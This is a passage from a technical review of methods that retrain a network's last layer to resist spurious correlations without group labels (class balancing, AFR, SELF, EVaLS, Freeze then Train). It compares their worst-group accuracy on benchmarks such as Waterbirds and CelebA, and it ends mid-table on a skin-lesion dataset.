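DFR requires a group label for every example in its reweighting set, so someone must have noticed the spurious attribute beforehand and recorded it for hundreds or thousands of examples. Qiu and colleagues object that in most real problems nobody knows the spurious attribute in advance, and that DFR cannot run without group-labeled data.

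The case for doing without these labels rests on the same observation as JTT, which is that minority examples are overrepresented among an ERM network's errors. The idea works more easily on held-out data, where the errors on minority groups persist however long the network trains. A network trained to convergence makes almost no errors on its own training set, so JTT has to stop the first network early and tune the stopping point.

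Four methods build a reweighting set without group labels. All still use class labels (waterbird or landbird), and some also need group labels to choose settings such as penalty strength.

### Balancing only the classes

The simplest of the four methods, class-balanced last-layer retraining, does not use the model's errors. LaBonte and colleagues created it by changing one step in their own version of DFR, which trains the last layer by stochastic gradient descent with a fixed L2 penalty and samples examples so that every group appears equally often. The class-balanced method instead samples every class equally often and keeps the groups within each class in their natural proportions. The reweighting set is half of the validation set.

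LaBonte and colleagues did not tune any settings for this method, so it needs no group labels for tuning either. Their only change from the ERM training settings was to raise the number of passes over the CelebA data from 20 to 100. The table gives WGA in percent, averaged over three runs. The ERM baseline also balances the classes, and its training data includes the held-out half.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
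|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| LLR without balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Class-balanced LLR | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| DFR (same code) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

On average, class-balanced retraining reaches 94% of DFR's score, compared with 76% for retraining without any balancing. It matches DFR on two datasets but falls well short on the other two. The validation counts explain most of this pattern. The next table shows the share of the reweighting set that comes from one of the worst groups, before and after each kind of balancing.

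| Dataset | Group | No balancing | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.5% | 29.1% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because each class in the validation set is already split evenly between the two backgrounds. The score of 92.6% is therefore not evidence that group labels are unnecessary when the held-out data are skewed. On CivilComments, class balancing also comes close to group balancing, since the main imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

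On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3.0%, yet WGA rises from 41.9% to 73.7%. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set of 92 images per group and replaced blond men with blond women. WGA was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with about two, which is still well above the 44.1% of ordinary ERM. Much of DFR's gain on CelebA thus comes from balancing blond against non-blond, which requires no knowledge of gender. A method based on the model's errors would have to recover the remaining 13 points between class-balanced retraining and DFR.

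This works even when the original network was trained without class balancing. When LaBonte and colleagues started from ordinary ERM features, class-balanced retraining scored 92.3% on Waterbirds and 71.1% on CelebA, close to the results above. They also report gains when the held-out data come from the training set. The explanation for this "free lunch" is disputed and is discussed in a later section.

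### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu and colleagues' automatic feature reweighting (AFR) uses the errors directly. It splits the training set at random, trains an ERM network on 80% of it, and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Both parts have the original skew between groups. To counteract the skew, AFR gives each held-out example $i$ a weight that depends on $\hat p_i$, the probability that the ERM network assigned to the correct class:

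$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma \hat p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma \hat p_j)}.$$

The factor $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, which corrects for unequal class sizes. The setting $\gamma \ge 0$ controls how much the network's errors affect the weights. At $\gamma = 0$, the weights only balance the classes. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example that the network got completely wrong ($\hat p_i$ near 0) gets about 81 times the weight of one in the same class that it got completely right ($\hat p_i$ near 1).

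AFR computes the weights once and then minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \lambda\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the new last layer and $\hat\phi$ for those of the ERM network. DFR's penalty pulls the weights toward zero, but this one pulls them toward their old values. A very large $\lambda$ would leave the ERM classifier unchanged. A moderate one keeps the new layer from sacrificing the majority groups or overfitting to a handful of heavily weighted examples.

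On Waterbirds the weights come close to balancing the groups, although AFR never sees the background labels:

| Group | Share of training images | Share of AFR weight at $\gamma = 4.4$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 23% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 31% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 31% |

A fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so each of these images carries almost 3% of the total weight. That is little data for fitting 2,048 weights, but it works surprisingly well. The next table gives WGA in percent. The figures come from earlier papers, except for AFR's own scores and the DFR scores given in the previous section.

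| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 | – | 68.9 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

AFR is within 2.5 points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA. Its Waterbirds score is stronger evidence that group labels can be replaced than the score from class-balanced retraining, because AFR fits the new layer on images with the original 95:5 skew. AFR adds 6% to the training time of ERM on average, while JTT triples it and Correct-n-Contrast multiplies it by more than six.

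The exact formula matters little. Qiu and colleagues replaced the exponential with $(1-\hat p_i)^\gamma$ or $\hat p_i^{-\gamma}$ and still got a WGA of about 89% on Waterbirds. AFR also does little harm when there may be no spurious correlation to remove. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the worst class fell from 89.6% to 89.3%. This matters to anyone who chose AFR because they did not know the spurious attribute.

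Hill and colleagues argue that AFR and class-balanced retraining both work by implicitly balancing the groups. This interpretation fits the Waterbirds weights well and suggests where AFR should fail. A later section compares it with rival interpretations.

### Why errors cannot balance CelebA

On CelebA, AFR scores six points below DFR. Blond men are the ERM network's worst group and blond women its second worst, but the training set has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men. Raising the weight of poorly predicted blond people therefore mostly raises the weight of women. At $\gamma = 0$, blond men have too little weight for the new layer to fit them well. At $\gamma = 4$, accuracy improves for blond people of both sexes but drops for everyone else.

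Rarity alone does not explain the problem. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 19 to 1, yet AFR gives the two groups equal weight. What matters is how well the predictions separate the groups. Any rule that sees only the prediction and the class label must give the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman with the same $\hat p$. Let $N_m(p)$ and $N_w(p)$ be the numbers of blond men and blond women whose predicted probability is about $p$. For any weighting function $\omega(p) \ge 0$,

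$$\frac{\sum_p \omega(p)\,N_m(p)}{\sum_p \omega(p)\,N_w(p)} \;\le\; \max_p \frac{N_m(p)}{N_w(p)}.$$

Blond men and blond women can be balanced only if the men are at least as numerous as the women at some predicted probability $\hat p$. On CelebA, women far outnumber men even where $\hat p$ is low. The Waterbirds network, by contrast, relies so heavily on the background that the images it predicts worst are mostly minority images.

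Qiu and colleagues tested whether a learned rule could do better by training a small neural network to assign weights from the ERM network's predicted probabilities and the true class label. The training loss was the average distance of the four groups' total weights from one quarter, so it used the group labels that AFR lacks. The network still could not balance the groups. One small network's failure does not prove that no function would work. A sufficiently irregular function could pick out individual images by their exact probabilities, but it would in effect memorize the group labels and be useless on new data.

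The logarithm of the weights that this network learned fell roughly linearly as $\hat p$ rose, as AFR assumes. AFR's formula is therefore close to the best that a simple rule of this kind can achieve. When Qiu and colleagues weighted each example by the inverse of its true group's size, WGA on CelebA reached as high as 86%, four points above AFR. The network's features and the held-out images were good enough for that score, but the predictions did not contain enough information about which images to emphasize.

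Correct-n-Contrast gets 88.8% on CelebA without group labels in training, so the ceiling applies to methods that only reweight examples according to the ERM network's predictions. Correct-n-Contrast avoids the ceiling by changing the features, which takes much more computation.

### Selecting a few examples to label

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which selects a small part of the held-out data and discards the rest. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models, $X$ the held-out data, and $c$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are. SELF chooses the $n$ examples on which the outputs differ most:

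$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n}\; \sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big).$$

It then fine-tunes the last layer on $D$ with balanced classes. Unlike DFR, it starts from the ERM weights, to reduce the risk of overfitting to such a small set. The four variants differ in what they compare:

- Misclassification compares the ERM network's output with the true label, using the cross-entropy loss.
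- Early-stop misclassification does the same for a copy of the network from early in training.
- Dropout disagreement compares the ERM network with itself after randomly switching off some of the inputs to its last layer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
- Early-stop disagreement compares the ERM network with its early-stopped copy, again using the KL divergence.

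The two disagreement variants can choose examples before anyone has labeled them, so SELF then needs class labels only for the $n$ examples it has selected. LaBonte and colleagues tried $n = 20$, 100 and 500 and kept the best, so not every result used $n = 20$. Larger sets generally did better, except on MultiNLI.

They report using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. That is true of the four datasets combined, since even 500 labels from each would total 2,000 out of 74,355, but it cannot be true of Waterbirds alone, where the held-out half has 600 images and 20 labels are already 3.3%.

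The table compares WGA in percent. "Random" means that SELF picks its $n$ examples at random.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced LLR | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| SELF, early-stop misclassification | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
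| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR (same code) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Early-stop disagreement is the most consistent variant. It is within about three points of DFR on every dataset, and on CelebA it closes most of the gap between class balancing and DFR.

On CelebA, early-stop disagreement beats class-balanced retraining by 10.2 points, but random selection, at 80.2%, beats it by 6.5 points too. Something other than the choice of examples must therefore account for much of the improvement, though the exact share is uncertain because random selection's standard deviation is 6.4 points. Tuning may be one cause. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels from the other half of the validation set to choose $n$, the learning rate and, where relevant, the early checkpoint or dropout rate, but they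 tuned nothing this way for class-balanced retraining. Starting from the ERM weights may also help.

The composition of the selected sets supports the same conclusion. On CelebA, early-stop disagreement selected 2% blond men, barely more than the 1% in the held-out data, while misclassification selected 25%, the same share as in a group-balanced set, yet the two variants have nearly the same WGA. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance alone does not explain their results and that the choice of examples probably matters too. On MultiNLI, by contrast, random selection hardly improves on class-balanced retraining, so the six-point gain there seems to come from the selection.

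### Why disagreement can work better than misclassification

Besides minority examples, a model's errors include mislabeled and extremely difficult examples, which a linear layer on fixed features may be unable to fit. After SELF fine-tuned the last layer on misclassified examples, accuracy on the held-out training data was 25.3% on CelebA, 0.4% on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. With early-stop disagreement, accuracy was 79.9%, 58.1% and 52.6%. Two models tend to disagree on uncertain examples, and the new layer can learn more from those than from examples that both models confidently get wrong.

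The MultiNLI scores don't fit this explanation. Early-stop misclassification has the best WGA there (73.3%), even though its accuracy on the held-out training data is 0.0%. A short fine-tuning run can apparently improve the classifier without fitting the examples it trains on. AFR seems to do something similar on MultiNLI. Qiu and colleagues searched $\gamma$ values of 100 and above, which put nearly all the weight on the examples with the worst predictions, and obtained 73.4%.

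Misclassification has a second weakness, which appears on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues found that networks trained on this dataset rely more on the spurious attribute as training goes on, and WGA falls, which is the opposite of what methods such as JTT assume. The early network's errors are then a poor guide to the worst group, but a difference between the two networks remains informative whichever of them is more biased. Early-stop disagreement scores 79.1% on CivilComments, compared with 65.8% for early-stop misclassification.

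LaBonte and colleagues prove a version of this claim for a simplified model. Both networks have the same features and differ only in how the last layer weights them:

$$f(x) = \alpha\,z_c(x) + \beta\,z_s(x) + r(x),$$

where $z_c$ is the core feature, $z_s$ is the spurious feature and $r$ is the sum of all the other, "junk" features. The label $y$ is the sign of $z_c$. The spurious feature has the same sign as $y$ in the majority group and the opposite sign in the minority group. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ is the same for both networks, so one that relies more on the spurious feature relies correspondingly less on the core feature. Subtracting the two outputs removes the junk terms and leaves

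$$\big|f_{\text{ERM}}(x) - f_{\text{early}}(x)\big| = \big|\beta_{\text{ERM}} - \beta_{\text{early}}\big|\;\big|z_c(x) - z_s(x)\big|.$$

If a majority and a minority example have the same label and their features have the same sizes in both, $|z_c| = c$ and $|z_s| = d$, the last factor is $|c - d|$ for the majority example and $c + d$ for the minority example. The minority example therefore always produces more disagreement, by an amount proportional to $2\min(c, d)$.

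Suppose $c = d = 1$, the label is positive and there are no junk features. One network has $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$, and the other has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$. Both give the majority example a score of 1, but the minority example gets $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ from the first and $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ from the second. Moving weight between the two features can therefore flip the prediction when they conflict, even though it leaves the score unchanged when they agree. The formula contains only the absolute difference between the two values of $\beta$, so it does not matter which network is more biased.

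The theorem compares matched pairs of examples and does not guarantee a balanced selected set. A majority example with unusual feature values can still produce more disagreement than a typical minority example. The theorem also measures disagreement by total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the predicted probabilities. When LaBonte and colleagues used that measure on CelebA, WGA was 72.9%, 11 points lower than with KL divergence and no better than class balancing alone. The theorem therefore explains how disagreement can reveal minority examples, but not why SELF does well on CelebA.

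### Removing group labels from the choice of settings

AFR and SELF both use group labels to choose their settings. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) set out to eliminate this use too. Their method, environment-based validation and loss-based sampling (EVaLS), randomly splits the validation set into two halves, one for fitting the last layer and one for choosing settings.

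In the first half, EVaLS ranks the examples of each class by the ERM network's loss and keeps the $k$ highest and the $k$ lowest. The high-loss examples stand in for the minority group and the low-loss examples for the majority group. This gives $2k$ examples per class, so the classes are balanced and the groups should be closer to balanced. EVaLS then trains the new last layer on this set with an L1 penalty, as in DFR.

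Keeping the low-loss examples matters because training only on the hard cases, as SELF's misclassification variant does, can make the classifier overcorrect. Ghaznavi and colleagues also tried replacing the highest- and lowest-loss examples with misclassified examples and an equal number of randomly chosen correct ones. WGA fell from 88.4% to 77.8% on Waterbirds but stayed about the same on CelebA (85.9% against 85.3%).

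They prove that taking examples from the two ends can balance the groups exactly if the logits of each group within a class are normally distributed and the minority group's logits are more spread out than the majority's. There are then always two cutoffs beyond which the examples include equal numbers from both groups, because the wider distribution has more examples far enough out in the tails, however rare its group is. The spread condition holds for blond people in CelebA, where the standard deviation is 7.64 for men and 6.48 for women.

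But the proposition doesn't give the number of examples beyond those cutoffs. The paper's means for blond men and women are −1.02 and 6.42, and half of the validation set has about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. With these numbers, a perfectly balanced set could contain only about 30 blond images under the normal model. EVaLS takes at least 50 from each end on CelebA. At $k = 50$, roughly 20 of the 100 blond images would be of men under the same model. That is well below half, but more than three times their 6% share of the blond images in the data, so EVaLS reduces the imbalance without removing it.

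To choose $k$ and the penalty, EVaLS needs a substitute for WGA on the second half. It uses an existing method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), to divide those examples into two subsets, or environments, that the ERM network treats very differently. EIIL gives each example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and defines the weighted loss

$$\tilde R^e(\omega) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(\omega\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

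where $\Phi(x_i)$ is the network's output and $\omega$ is a single number that scales it. EIIL then adjusts the probabilities to make the slope of this loss at $\omega = 1$ as steep as possible. The slope is steep when the network is badly overconfident or underconfident on a subset. A network that relies on the background is overconfident where the background misleads it, so the split tends to separate minority from majority examples. Dividing each environment by class gives four subsets on a two-class problem. EVaLS chooses the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst of these subsets.

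The inferred environments only roughly match the true groups. The minority share differs between the two environments by 50.5 percentage points among waterbirds, but by only 14.1 points among blond people in CelebA. Even this rough match is enough for EVaLS to choose its settings. The table gives WGA in percent for EVaLS and for EVaLS-GL, a version that chooses its settings with true group labels. UrbanCars is a set of artificial images in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car.

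| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 66.4 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| EVaLS | 88.4 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| EVaLS-GL | 89.4 | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 79.6 |

Replacing the true groups with inferred environments lowers the score by at most 1.4 points. On CelebA, EVaLS comes within three points of DFR without any group labels and scores higher than AFR, which uses them for tuning. EVaLS may outscore AFR partly because it draws on the validation set, while AFR fits its last layer on a fifth of the training set. EVaLS's score on Waterbirds is less impressive, since class-balanced retraining reached 92.6% by using the whole held-out half. That half was already balanced within each class, so selecting examples by their loss probably discarded useful data.

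UrbanCars shows a possible advantage of not using group labels. The group labels in its training and validation sets cover only one of the two spurious attributes, so DFR balances that one and may leave the other correlated with the label. Ghaznavi and colleagues examined this problem with images made of two halves. The top half shows a vehicle or an animal, which determines the label, and the bottom half shows a digit or a piece of clothing, in red or green. The kind of object at the bottom and its color both correlate with the label, but the group labels cover only the kind of object.

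In a test with two spurious attributes, the model's own errors were a better guide than incomplete group labels, but a much worse guide than complete ones. When color agreed with the label 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy over all combinations of label and attributes was 36.8% for ERM, 42.7% for DFR, 48.5% for EVaLS-GL and 51.2% for EVaLS. Among the three retraining methods, those that used fewer group labels did better, because those labels ignored the color. With labels for both attributes, DFR reached about 77%, almost 35 points higher than with labels for one.

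EVaLS is also limited to strong spurious correlations. Among the toxic comments in CivilComments, the minority share differed by only 0.8 points between the inferred environments, and the differences on MultiNLI were very small. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore regard both datasets as outside the method's scope. EVaLS-GL, which uses true group labels for tuning, scored 68.0% on CivilComments and 75.1% on MultiNLI, where DFR scored 74.7%.

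### How much the settings depend on group labels

The phrase "without group labels" often refers only to the training set. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, learns features without group labels but uses group-labeled validation data both to fit the last layer and to select the model. The next table lists these two uses separately for the methods in this section, with DFR for comparison.

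| Method | Labels for fitting the last layer | Labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced LLR | class | none (fixed settings) |
| AFR | class | group |
| SELF, disagreement | class, for selected examples only | group |
| EVaLS | class | class |
| DFR | group | group |

The second use matters a great deal for AFR. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues searched 33 values of $\gamma$ and five of $\lambda$, and they also chose the stopping point by validation WGA. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, about 12 times as many as AFR has for fitting its last layer. A later section covers how many of these group labels AFR needs.

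Without tuning, AFR still usually beats ERM, but by less. Qiu and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with no penalty at four values of $\gamma$, with the following WGA:

| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

ERM scores 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The best $\gamma$ for CelebA is 2, which scores eight points below the best on Waterbirds, and the best $\gamma$ for Waterbirds scores nine points below the best on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues say AFR's performance on CelebA is almost constant in $\gamma$, but they could use group labels to choose when to stop those runs. With a fixed number of steps, the scores range over 20 points.

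Ghaznavi and colleagues tested the same dependence by tuning AFR on the environments inferred by EIIL. AFR's WGA was 82.6% on Waterbirds and 72.5% on CelebA, about eight and ten points below its usual scores. DFR lost much less when tuned the same way, scoring 92.2% and 85.6%. They report that EVaLS outperforms both methods in this comparison, but these DFR scores are higher than those of EVaLS on both datasets. A poor choice of penalty does limited damage in DFR because its reweighting set is balanced whatever the penalty, whereas AFR's $\gamma$ also determines how balanced the data are.

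The model's errors are a risky basis for choosing settings. In one variant of EVaLS, Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced EIIL's environments with a split between examples the ERM network classified correctly and those it misclassified. WGA on CelebA fell from 85.3% to 48.4%, hardly better than ERM, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points. They suggest that mislabeled and corrupted images caused the drop. A robust classifier should disagree with an incorrect label, so choosing settings by accuracy on mislabeled images can favor a worse classifier. These images are only some of many in the reweighting set, but in the subset of errors they can determine which classifier is selected.

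## The view that a new last layer cannot repair poor features

Every method described so far keeps the embedding fixed and changes only the last layer's weights, which works if the core feature has its own direction there. But a network may mix the core and spurious features in the embedding. Researchers call such features entangled, and if they are mixed thoroughly enough, no choice of data for retraining the last layer can fully separate them.

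### When only the sum survives

Suppose the embedding has a single entry $s = z_c + z_s$, where $z_c$ and $z_s$ are the features for the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ from the earlier worked example.

| Label $y$ | Attribute $a$ | Group | Mean of $s$ |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 | majority | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | majority | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | minority | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | minority | 0 |

The noise is the same in every group, so $s$ has the same distribution in both minority groups. A classifier that receives only $s$ must therefore predict $y = 1$ equally often in the two. If it does so for a fraction $q$ of the examples, its accuracy is $q$ in one minority group and $1 - q$ in the other, and

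$$\text{WGA} \le \min(q,\, 1-q) \le \tfrac12.$$

Changing the weight only rescales $s$, and changing the threshold raises accuracy on one minority group while lowering it on the other. Group-balanced data, a larger reweighting set and even a nonlinear classifier do not change the limit. With the threshold at zero, the classifier is the equal-weight one from the earlier example, which gets 50% of the minority examples right. Refitting reached 84.1% in that example only because the two features were available separately.

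Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and entangled entries do less harm when they contain different mixtures of $z_c$ and $z_s$. If one entry is $u_1 = z_c + z_s$ and another is $u_2 = z_c - z_s$, the last layer can add them to get $2z_c$. Recovering $z_c$ is harder when the mixtures are nearly alike. If $u_2$ is instead $z_c + 0.9z_s$, the last layer needs the combination $10u_2 - 9u_1$. These large weights magnify any independent noise in the two entries more than 13 times, and DFR's L1 penalty discourages weights of that size.

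The additive logits on Waterbirds, mentioned earlier, don't show whether a linear layer can separate the bird's contribution to the embedding from the background's. If each adds something to every entry of the embedding, the logits will be additive either way.

### Two cases where refitting falls well short

Kirichenko and colleagues themselves report one such case, a Waterbirds network trained from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. DFR raised its WGA from 6.9% to only 53.9%, whereas the pretrained network reached 92.9% with DFR. They attribute this to the dataset's small size. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR still reached 85.0% without pretraining, only 3.3 points below its score with pretraining.

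A very strong spurious correlation can also limit how much last-layer retraining helps. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) applied DFR to images that combine handwritten digits with photographs of cars, trucks, dogs and cats. In training, a spurious cue predicted the label perfectly. DFR raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, about halfway to the baseline of 87.8%. The network could still distinguish vehicles from animals, so a coarse version of the core feature had survived. The paper suggests that the intermediate layers may have lost the finer distinctions.

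### Noise and the choice of features

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if the core feature has less irreducible noise than the spurious feature. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict, for instance because some labels are wrong. Spurious noise is the extent to which the spurious feature departs from the label.

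In their model the label is a number, and an input has a core part $x_1$ and a spurious part $x_2$:

$$y = x_1\beta + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} y\gamma^\top + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in training,}\\ \varepsilon_{\text{spu}} & \text{in the refitting and test data.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are unit vectors. The noise terms have mean zero, with standard deviation $\eta_{\text{core}}$ for the core part and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ in each direction for the spurious part. The spurious part depends on the label in training and is only noise afterwards. The network has two linear layers, $f(x) = xWb$, where $W$ is the feature extractor and $b$ is the last layer.

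During training, the network has two noisy measurements of $y$, namely $x_1\beta$ and $x_2\gamma$. If it gives them weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, its squared error averages $\alpha^2\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. This is smallest at

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

the usual rule for averaging two measurements of unequal quality. The best predictor uses both features, which explains why training does not simply ignore the core feature when a spurious one is available. But the noisier the core feature is, the less of it enters the mixture.

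The consequence for refitting is easiest to see when the embedding is a single number, $u = \alpha\,x_1\beta + (1-\alpha)\,x_2\gamma$. In the new data only the first term carries any information. To restore the core signal to full strength, the last layer has to multiply $u$ by $1/\alpha$, which also multiplies the spurious noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The average squared error becomes

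$$\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right)^{2}\eta_{\text{spu}}^2 = \eta_{\text{core}}^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right).$$

The first factor, $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, is the smallest error that any model could achieve. The factor in parentheses is the price of the mixture.

Ye and colleagues prove that the same factor is an upper limit for wider embeddings after long training, provided that $\eta_{\text{core}} < \eta_{\text{spu}}$. If the core noise is a third of the spurious noise, refitting therefore comes within about 11% of the minimum error. For $\eta_{\text{core}} > \eta_{\text{spu}}$ they prove a lower limit instead. The error is at least

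$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\,\min(1, \kappa)$$

times the minimum, where $\kappa$ depends on the inputs and the learned weights. With three times as much core noise as spurious noise, this gives at least 5.5 times the minimum error if $\kappa \ge 1$, but the guarantee is weak when $\kappa$ is small.

The proofs assume a linear network, squared error and unlimited data, so they identify a mechanism but don't give exact thresholds for a real image network. The theory fits DFR's success on Waterbirds, where the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images and Ye and colleagues put the core noise at zero. The mislabeled birds discussed earlier raise the core noise slightly, though probably not to 5%. The worked example with two features is on the unfavorable side, because the core feature alone is wrong 15.9% of the time and the spurious one only 5%.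 Refitting succeeded in that example because the embedding was assumed to keep the two features separate.

### Freezing some features before training

The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train (FTT), protects some features from the influence of the labels:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained feature extractor. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and keep enough of them to fill a fraction $p$ of the new embedding. Freeze this part.
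2. Make a second copy of the pretrained extractor to supply the remaining features.
3. Join the two sets of features and train the second copy and a linear layer with ERM.
4. Refit the last layer on balanced data, as in DFR.

PCA never uses the labels, so a core feature in the frozen part stays there even if the spurious feature predicts the label better. Ye and colleagues prove that in their model the error after refitting the last layer then converges to the minimum for almost all noise levels. The proof assumes that the core signal lies within the directions of greatest variance and that PCA keeps enough of them. A detail that matters for the label but accounts for little of the variation between images could fall outside those directions. FTT also has to run two extractors on every new image.

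To test the theory, Ye and colleagues added core noise to Waterbirds by flipping up to 10% of the labels while keeping the spurious noise at 5%. The training and refitting labels were noisy, but the test labels were not. The scores below are the percent accuracy on the background with the lower accuracy. They average over waterbirds and landbirds, so they are not comparable with the WGA over four groups used elsewhere. All the methods refit the last layer.

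| Core noise | ERM | JTT | FTT ($p = 0.25$) | PCA of pretrained features ($p = 1$) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| 2% | 93.6 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| 8% | 88.5 | 82.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 78.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

ERM training on Waterbirds improves on the pretrained features by 1.8 points with clean labels but makes them 5.5 points worse with 10% label noise. The ERM-trained and pretrained features are about equal at 4% noise, and the ERM-trained features are clearly worse at 6%, so training starts to hurt close to the 5% that the theory suggests. Noise in the refitting labels cannot explain the decline, because the pretrained features are refitted on the same noisy labels and stay near 93%.

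JTT does worse than ERM at every noise level because it emphasizes misclassified examples, many of which now have wrong labels. CVaR-DRO, which trains on the examples with the highest loss, scored 77.8% at every noise level from 6% upward. That is exactly the share of landbirds on each background in the test set, so it probably predicted "landbird" for every image, which would make its WGA over four groups zero.

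A large network can memorize flipped labels whether or not a spurious attribute is present, and this might also damage the features. A second experiment addresses this by varying both core and spurious noise in Dominoes, a dataset in which each image joins a photograph of a car or truck (core) to a handwritten 0 or 1 (spurious). Each kind of noise took five values from 0% to 20%. ERM training improved the refitted accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was lower, but reduced it by up to 12 points when the core noise was high and the spurious noise low. At a fixed level of core noise, ERM training helped more when spurious noise was higher, which memorization alone would not predict.

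CelebA fits the theory less well. Ye and colleagues removed most of the non-blond women to reduce the spurious noise to 6%, yet ERM training improved on the pretrained features by 0.5 points at 10% core noise. FTT's lead over ERM on CelebA never exceeded 0.7 points.

The Waterbirds results also leave some doubt about how much the FTT algorithm itself contributes. Averaged over the six noise levels, FTT scores 93.1%, while PCA of the pretrained features scores 92.9% without any training of the extractor on Waterbirds. Pretraining on ImageNet had already produced most of the features that FTT preserves. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PCA would not work on a randomly initialized network, which would need some other unsupervised training first.

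### Skin lesions and colored patches

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) looks for entangled features in a medical classifier. The dataset, ISIC Skin, has 17,881 images of benign lesions and 2,513 of malignant ones. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do, so a network can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

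DFR needs examples of all four groups, but there were no malignant images with patches. Le and colleagues created them by adding patches to 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. They then refitted the last layer on 240 images, 60 from each group. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
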